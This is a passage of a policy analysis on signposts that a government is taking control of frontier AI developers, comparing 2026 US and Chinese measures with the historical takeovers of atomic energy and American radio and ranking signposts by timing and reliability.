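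Since then Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has taken on more of this work. He leads an AI task force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). In November Clayton was also due to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

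Moving duties from one agency to another takes no control from developers, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of a transfer to the state. But it affects how easily anyone could detect or challenge a later transfer. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers than a small civilian unit does, which is a good reason to involve it. However, Lawfare notes that the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical weapons, and that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models.

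### China's different starting point

The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" for the influence that Chinese officials already have over private developers. Officials are pressing state-owned enterprises to expand computing capacity, and the latest five-year plan covers public purchases of computing services and the evaluation of models. Officials can use these measures to draw a developer into national projects without changing its owner.

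In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China, because large private firms resemble state-owned ones in their subsidies, their closeness to officials and their role in carrying out policy. They found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms were current or former members of party or state bodies such as legislatures and advisory conferences. Business owners can also use those seats to lobby, so in China too it can be unclear whether the state is influencing a firm or being influenced by it.

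A Chinese official delaying a new model is much less surprising than an American one doing so, because the Chinese state already intervenes in technology companies. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticized China's financial regulators, they stopped the share sale of his company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023, China has also required developers to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment.

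Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that in the United States, a state-appointed director joins a developer's board in 20% of cases where a transfer is under way and in 2% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the appointment raises the estimated probability of a transfer from 20% to 71%. If such appointments are common in China, and the figures there are 60% and 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 23%. The same reasoning applies to small state shareholdings like the one in ByteDance's subsidiary.

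One solution is to choose a starting date, record who would probably prevail on each decision in each country, and then look for changes. The starting positions below are rough judgments.

| Decision | United States, January 2025 | China, January 2025 | What would be news in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer decides | Developer decides after registration | Officials choose launch dates or customers for individual models |
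| Training | Developer decides | Developer decides within state guidance | Officials order a developer to train or abandon a particular model |
| Computing power | Companies decide | Companies decide, with state guidance and some state capacity | Officials take capacity from paying customers |
| Model weights | Developer decides | Developer decides, and several publish theirs | Officials ban publication or take custody |

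A ban on publishing weights would be relatively easy to notice, because developers that had regularly published them would stop. Observers would still have to rule out a commercial reason, such as a wish to charge for access.

Observers who measure only change would miss a government that already controlled everything, so they should also record the starting level of state control. In China, registration already gives the state power over releases, even if it never adds another requirement.

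A formal seizure in China would still be significant, but mainly as a sign that the state's guidance of companies had failed. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan, but even then to begin with tighter licensing, a larger role for the party inside companies, and control over computing power. If a Chinese developer openly refused an instruction and kept operating as before, that would be more surprising than another state shareholding and would suggest that the state had less control than observers had assumed.

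## Which signposts come first and which come last

Which signposts come early depends on how the state goes about taking control, and there are at least three plausible ways.

### Three hypotheses about the order

Under the gradual ladder hypothesis, the state would first gain visibility into developers' work, then require them to get its permission, then integrate them into its own operations, and buy or seize them last, if at all. It would take each new step after the previous one had disappointed, with months or years in between, so outsiders would get plenty of warning.

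In a jump, a crisis such as a war or a stolen model leads officials to take several measures within days or weeks. After a long quiet period, the signposts would appear close together, in whatever order officials had the paperwork ready. The crisis itself would be the best warning. The Cairo Review, which describes the ladder, also expects American control to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, so the ladder and the jump can be combined.

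If money comes first, a developer gives up control in return for funding. In a scenario by jhallard, the government forces a developer to remove a model's refusals, and senior researchers leave. Investors lower their valuation of the company because officials might requisition its technology, and the company can no longer afford the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those purchases in return for board seats and more classified work, which brings clearance requirements. The government gains control through this rescue rather than through the coercion that started the sequence. By then the company has fallen behind its competitors, so the government controls something less valuable than it wanted.

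Different evidence would count against each hypothesis. A government reassigning chips before it had any say over releases would count against the ladder hypothesis. Ten years of small, unconnected measures would count against the jump hypothesis, and a rich developer losing control of its AI to a state would count against the money-first hypothesis.

All three assume that governments will become more involved. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect this as AI gains military and economic importance, and have seen no credible account of how light regulation could remain stable. They describe a path from light regulation to a national AI project but do not work out the order of the measures along it.

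### Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946

Atomic energy is the usual precedent for a state taking over a technology. The dates below come mainly from Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 history, and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.

| Event | Date | Distance from Army command |
|---|---|---|
| A physicist first contacts the Navy | March 1939 | 39 months before |
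| First federal money, $6,000 | 20 February 1940 | 28 months before |
| Journals start sending uranium papers to a physicists' committee | By June 1940 | 24 months before |
| First contract under the new defence research committee, $40,000 | 8 November 1940 | 19 months before |
| President Roosevelt tells the Army to build the weapons complex | 17 June 1942 | – |
| The Army chooses Oak Ridge for its first plants | 19 September 1942 | 3 months after |
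| The Atomic Energy Act becomes law | 1 August 1946 | 49 months after |

Secrecy about uranium research began with the scientists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared a German bomb and asked other physicists in early 1939 to stop publishing on uranium. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority. American and British physicists were willing to hold papers back, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused in April 1939, and the plan collapsed. The French results then helped start official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

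A year later Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy. An admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. By that summer they were doing so, through a committee under Gregory Breit that chose which papers journals should hold back. The government had declined to classify the field, and the Army took command only two years later, but a foreign reader who noticed the missing papers might have concluded that the field was already classified.

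The government also funded uranium research before it took control of it, but the sums were small. By November 1940 researchers had spent only about $3,200 of the first $6,000. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects together worth about $300,000, while the budget for radar research at MIT was several million. Anyone ranking secret projects by size would have overlooked uranium, but its 50-fold growth in funding over 21 months was a better sign of what was coming.

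The later steps came quickly. In the seven months after Roosevelt's instruction, the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, put Leslie Groves in charge and chose three sites. Within two days of his appointment, Groves had secured a higher priority rating for the project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. This was the wartime equivalent of a rated order for chips, and it came three months after the Army took command. Officials reorganized the project mainly in response to reports from British and American scientists that a bomb was feasible. They announced the reorganization just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack did not start the expansion.

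The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian commission the "exclusive owner" of nearly all plants that could produce bomb material, and gave it title to the material. The government already owned the large plants, having paid to build them, so the act mainly stopped anyone else from owning one. The act also imposed secrecy rules, which Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes as sweeping, six years after physicists had adopted their own.

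In this history, control passed step by step at first and then suddenly. It partly fits the money-first hypothesis, because the universities had no other source of funds on the scale they needed. But the public could have seen almost none of it. Most Americans learned of the project when the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945, more than three years after the Army took command. If each event is dated from when it became visible, nearly every signpost in the table was lagging.

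Nuclear technology differs from AI most in who held it at the start. In 1939, fission research belonged to a few academics who had no product, customers or investors, and several of them were urging the government to get involved. The state could own the industry by building it. AI developers already have working models, large revenues and shareholders, so a state would have to take over what they have or duplicate it at enormous cost. A small government grant therefore gives officials much less influence over an AI developer today than it gave them over a physics department in 1940.

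### American radio, 1912 to 1920

Radio is a closer parallel because private companies were already selling a service when the state took control. The state later gave most of that control back.

| Event | Date | Distance from Navy control |
|---|---|---|
| A law lets the president take over stations in wartime | 13 August 1912 | 56 months before |
| The government starts censoring messages to protect US neutrality | 5 August 1914 | 32 months before |
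| The Navy secretary asks Congress to buy all commercial stations | 26 December 1916 | 3 months before |
| The Navy takes control of all stations | 7 April 1917 | – |
| A House committee shelves the bill for a state monopoly | 16 January 1919 | 21 months after |
| General Electric sets up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) | 17 October 1919 | 30 months after |
| Commercial stations return to private hands | 1 March 1920 | 35 months after |

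By 1912 the only important American radio company was a subsidiary of British Marconi, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). American officials came to fear that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables. In December 1916 Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels argued that the stations had to be in government hands before the first hint of hostilities. Congress was still considering a bill when war came, and President Wilson's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) relied on the 1912 law instead. The Navy, which had 55 stations of its own, took over 59 commercial ones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

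After taking command of the stations, the Navy bought those of one company and Marconi's coastal stations during the war, without Congress's consent. Daniels then asked Congress to make the monopoly permanent. A congressman accused him of spending public money on a takeover that Congress had refused to approve, and the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Voters had just given control of both houses to the Republicans, who favoured private industry.

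The Navy then tried to persuade General Electric, which Marconi had offered more than $3 million for its best long-distance transmitters. In April 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, the acting Navy secretary, asked the company to consult the Navy before agreeing to anything. According to Howeth, naval officers appealed to the directors' patriotism and told one of them that the president was personally interested. General Electric dropped the sale, bought out the British shareholders and founded RCA. The new company's charter allowed only American citizens to be directors and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. A naval officer attended board meetings to present the government's views.

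The officer arrived in the boardroom six weeks before the Navy handed the stations back, when the Navy's influence over radio policy was already shrinking. An observer could still have mistaken his arrival for the beginning of state control. The request to General Electric also makes it harder to treat requests as a step towards state control. The company gave up something it wanted, so the Navy had power over it by Dahl's definition, but the result was a private near-monopoly in long-distance radio.

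The jump hypothesis fits radio best, since a declaration of war put dozens of commercial stations under the Navy within a day. The ladder hypothesis has some support, because the law of 1912, the censorship of 1914 and the bill of 1916 each went further than the last. The money-first hypothesis has almost no support, because the Navy bought stations only after it had taken charge of them.

Radio also shows a limit of the rule that a transfer counts if the state still controls the decision a year later. The Navy controlled radio for nearly three years, long enough to pass that test, but the transfer was not permanent.

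Radio differed from AI in two ways. A foreign company controlled most of the commercial business, so officials wanted to remove the owners, and the Navy had its own stations and operators, so it could run the service itself. The leading American AI developers have foreign investors but are under American control, and no government agency is known to be able to train a frontier model. So the US government has less reason to remove the owners than it did in 1917, and would find it harder to replace the developers' staff.

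### The 2026 events in sequence

In the table below, "threatened" means that officials or legislators raised a measure but did not adopt it. "Requested" means that officials asked for it, whether or not the company agreed. "Ordered" means that the measure was a formal instruction, and "enforced" means that it took effect against a company that objected. "Reversed" includes reversals by a court.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
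|---|---|---|
| 9 January | "Any lawful use" wording in all Pentagon AI contracts | Ordered |
| 24 February | Defense Production Act against Anthropic | Threatened |
| 27 February | End to federal use of Anthropic's products | Ordered |
| 3 March | Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two laws | Ordered |
| Early May | "Any lawful use" terms for seven companies | Requested |
| 2 June | Early government access to new models | Requested |
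| 2 June | Bill for a 50% public stake in the largest developers | Threatened |
| 12 June | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Enforced |
| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Requested |
| 30 June | Licence requirement for the two Anthropic models | Reversed |
| 8 July | Limits on GPT-5.6 | Reversed |
| 27 August | One of the two designations | Reversed |
| 25 September | The other designation, upheld on appeal | Enforced |
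| October, by one account | Pause in cryptography research | Requested |
| 6 December, when reported | Clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Threatened |

The threats did not escalate from mild to harsh. Officials threatened to use their harshest power in February, more than three months before they asked for early access to models, one of the mildest measures in the table. The measures that took effect fit that order better. The government gained some say over releases and probably over one area of research, but it isn't known to have directed what any developer trains.

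There was also a small jump, with six of the fifteen entries falling in the 37 days from 2 June to 8 July. An even spread would put fewer than two there. Most grew out of the same alarm about hacking. But two of the six are reversals, so the jump was partly undone, unlike the one in 1942.

The idea that money comes first has the least support. The government had no agreed stake in any frontier developer and had not rescued one. jhallard's scenario predicts that a public fight with the state would frighten investors away, but Anthropic fought the Pentagon for most of the year and still raised a great deal of money when it listed its shares in November. This is only a partial test, because the government never carried out the boycott that would have hurt the company most.

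The dates also mark when events happened, and outsiders could not always see them at the time. If the cryptography pause began in October, the public heard about it about two months later.

### Two forecasts to look back on

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the whole process in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected startling advances by 2025 or 2026, a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, which would come "slowly at first, then all at once". Developers would agree more or less voluntarily to merge, Congress would spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested that the developers might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and did not think literal nationalization was necessary.

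Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked these predictions on 21 May 2026. Most of the technological ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not; there had been no merger, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. That verdict was provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, and the mood in Washington changed within weeks. Aschenbrenner's date for the alarm now looks about right. But his chapter focuses on the state taking charge of building superintelligence, whereas in 2026 the state began by holding back finished products.

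His forecast and the Manhattan Project shouldn't count as separate support for a jump, because he modelled the forecast on the project, down to Fermi's $6,000.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. According to Knowt's study notes, also titled *AI 2027*, China nationalizes its AI research in mid-2026, OpenBrain quietly signs a defence contract late that year, and China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. In one of the two endings, the United States then centralizes computing power, merges its leading projects and brings in outside oversight. In a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five trailing companies' most ambitious projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The critic SE Gyges reads this as something like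 a business plan for OpenAI, and a compute order could indeed serve a company as well as the state.

AI 2027 put the defence contract too late. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year before the scenario's contract with the fictional developer OpenBrain. The scenario also seems to have been wrong that China would nationalize its developers, since The Cairo Review found in June 2026 that Beijing was steering them without doing so. The scenario does not expect the compute orders and mergers until 2027.

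Both forecasts place military contracts or official alarm before any control over computing power, and neither makes state ownership of the developers an early step. They agree partly because they come from people with similar backgrounds, since Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had both worked at OpenAI.

### A ranking of the signposts

The table times each signpost relative to the moment when the US government begins to direct what a developer trains, because control over releases can pass to the government much earlier. "Reliability" means how much seeing the signpost should raise an observer's estimate of the probability of a transfer. The last column gives a rough probability that the stated timing is right.

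| Signpost | Timing | Reliability | Visibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request to hold back a model or research | Leads by months or years | Low | Low, mostly leaks | 75% |
| Government blocks or narrows a release | Leads by months or years | Low once, higher if repeated | High | 75% |
| Military wins "any lawful use" terms | Leads | Low | Moderate | 65% |
| Government classifies a developer's own findings | Leads slightly or coincides | High | Very low | 50% |
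| Clearances for most frontier researchers | Coincides | High | Moderate | 60% |
| Order dividing chips among developers | Coincides or follows shortly | High | Low at first | 55% |
| Shares with vetoes over releases or uses | Lags | High | High for the shares, low for side agreements | 60% |
| Small passive shareholding | Any time | Very low | High | 80% |
| Self-expanding factories under state direction | Lags by years | High | Moderate | 90% |

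The signposts come in this order mainly because governments can take some steps more quickly and easily than others. A request takes a phone call and commits nobody to anything, and the June directive took a letter. Getting security clearances for a workforce takes most of a year, and building automated factories takes several years. A government that is unsure what it wants will usually try the easier measures first.

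Requests and release interventions also come first in the 2026 record, although nobody yet knows whether a transfer of control will follow. The radio history supports putting early restrictions on use near the top, since censorship began 32 months before the Navy took over. It also supports a low reliability score, because of what followed the request to General Electric.

The claim that clearances and compute orders coincide with the transfer is partly true by definition. Officials who decide who may work on the next model, or which company gets the chips for it, already have much of the control over training. Groves's priority rating suggests that compute orders may come slightly later, once a state has a project to prioritize.

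Ownership should be treated as two signposts, passive stakes and vetoes over models. In both histories, the state acquired property after it took command or at the same time. But the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered in July 2026 would, if accepted, have come well before any government direction of training. A passive stake can appear at any point and is weak evidence of a shift in control. Vetoes over models are more likely to come late, because a developer has little reason to grant them until officials already have power over it.

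The provisional order therefore holds after that change, with requests and release interventions first and ownership and automated industry last. It is the probable order if control passes by a ladder, or by a ladder that ends in a jump. As a rough guess, a lasting transfer in the United States would have a 50% chance of coming mainly by a ladder, 40% by a jump and 10% by money.

### Objections to the ranking

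In both histories, command came before the state bought companies' property or passed a law to secure its ownership, but two cases are very few. If the order were random, both would still show command coming first one time in four. The state also took control in both, so they provide little evidence of how often the early signs appear without the state taking control. That happened in the cryptography dispute of the 1970s, and probably in many more cases that historians never had reason to record. The argument from speed and cost is safer because it doesn't depend on these cases, but it explains the timing of signposts better than their reliability.

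The cases are also American. Weart's account allows a small comparison with Europe, where physicists in France, Germany and Britain began withholding uranium papers when war broke out in September 1939, well before most of their American colleagues. War seems to explain the timing better than national habits do. The ranking is harder to apply to China, where the state started with more control and state-directed factories could come early instead of last, and the confidence figures do not apply there.

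A crisis could reverse much of the order. After a catastrophic cyberattack, officials might commandeer a data centre before asking any developer to delay a model. Quick measures could then come in any order, but slow ones, such as vetting thousands of people or constructing facilities, would still take time. The most useful early signs of a sudden takeover may be powers already written into laws or draft bills. Wilson's general takeover of radio in 1917 relied on a law that was more than four years old. A recent equivalent is a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that, according to The Cairo Review, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. Such texts can give years of notice, but most lead to nothing.

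The early signs are also the easiest to undo, which weakens them as signposts. Governments try these measures early because they can drop them easily. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both ended within three weeks, so it is worth checking what remains after a reversal. In 1920 the Navy gave back the stations it had taken over but kept the coastal stations it had bought, and seven years later Congress gave it permanent authority to carry commercial messages where private service was lacking. In 2026 the directive against Anthropic lapsed, but the company's promises of wider early access and computing power for government testing remained.
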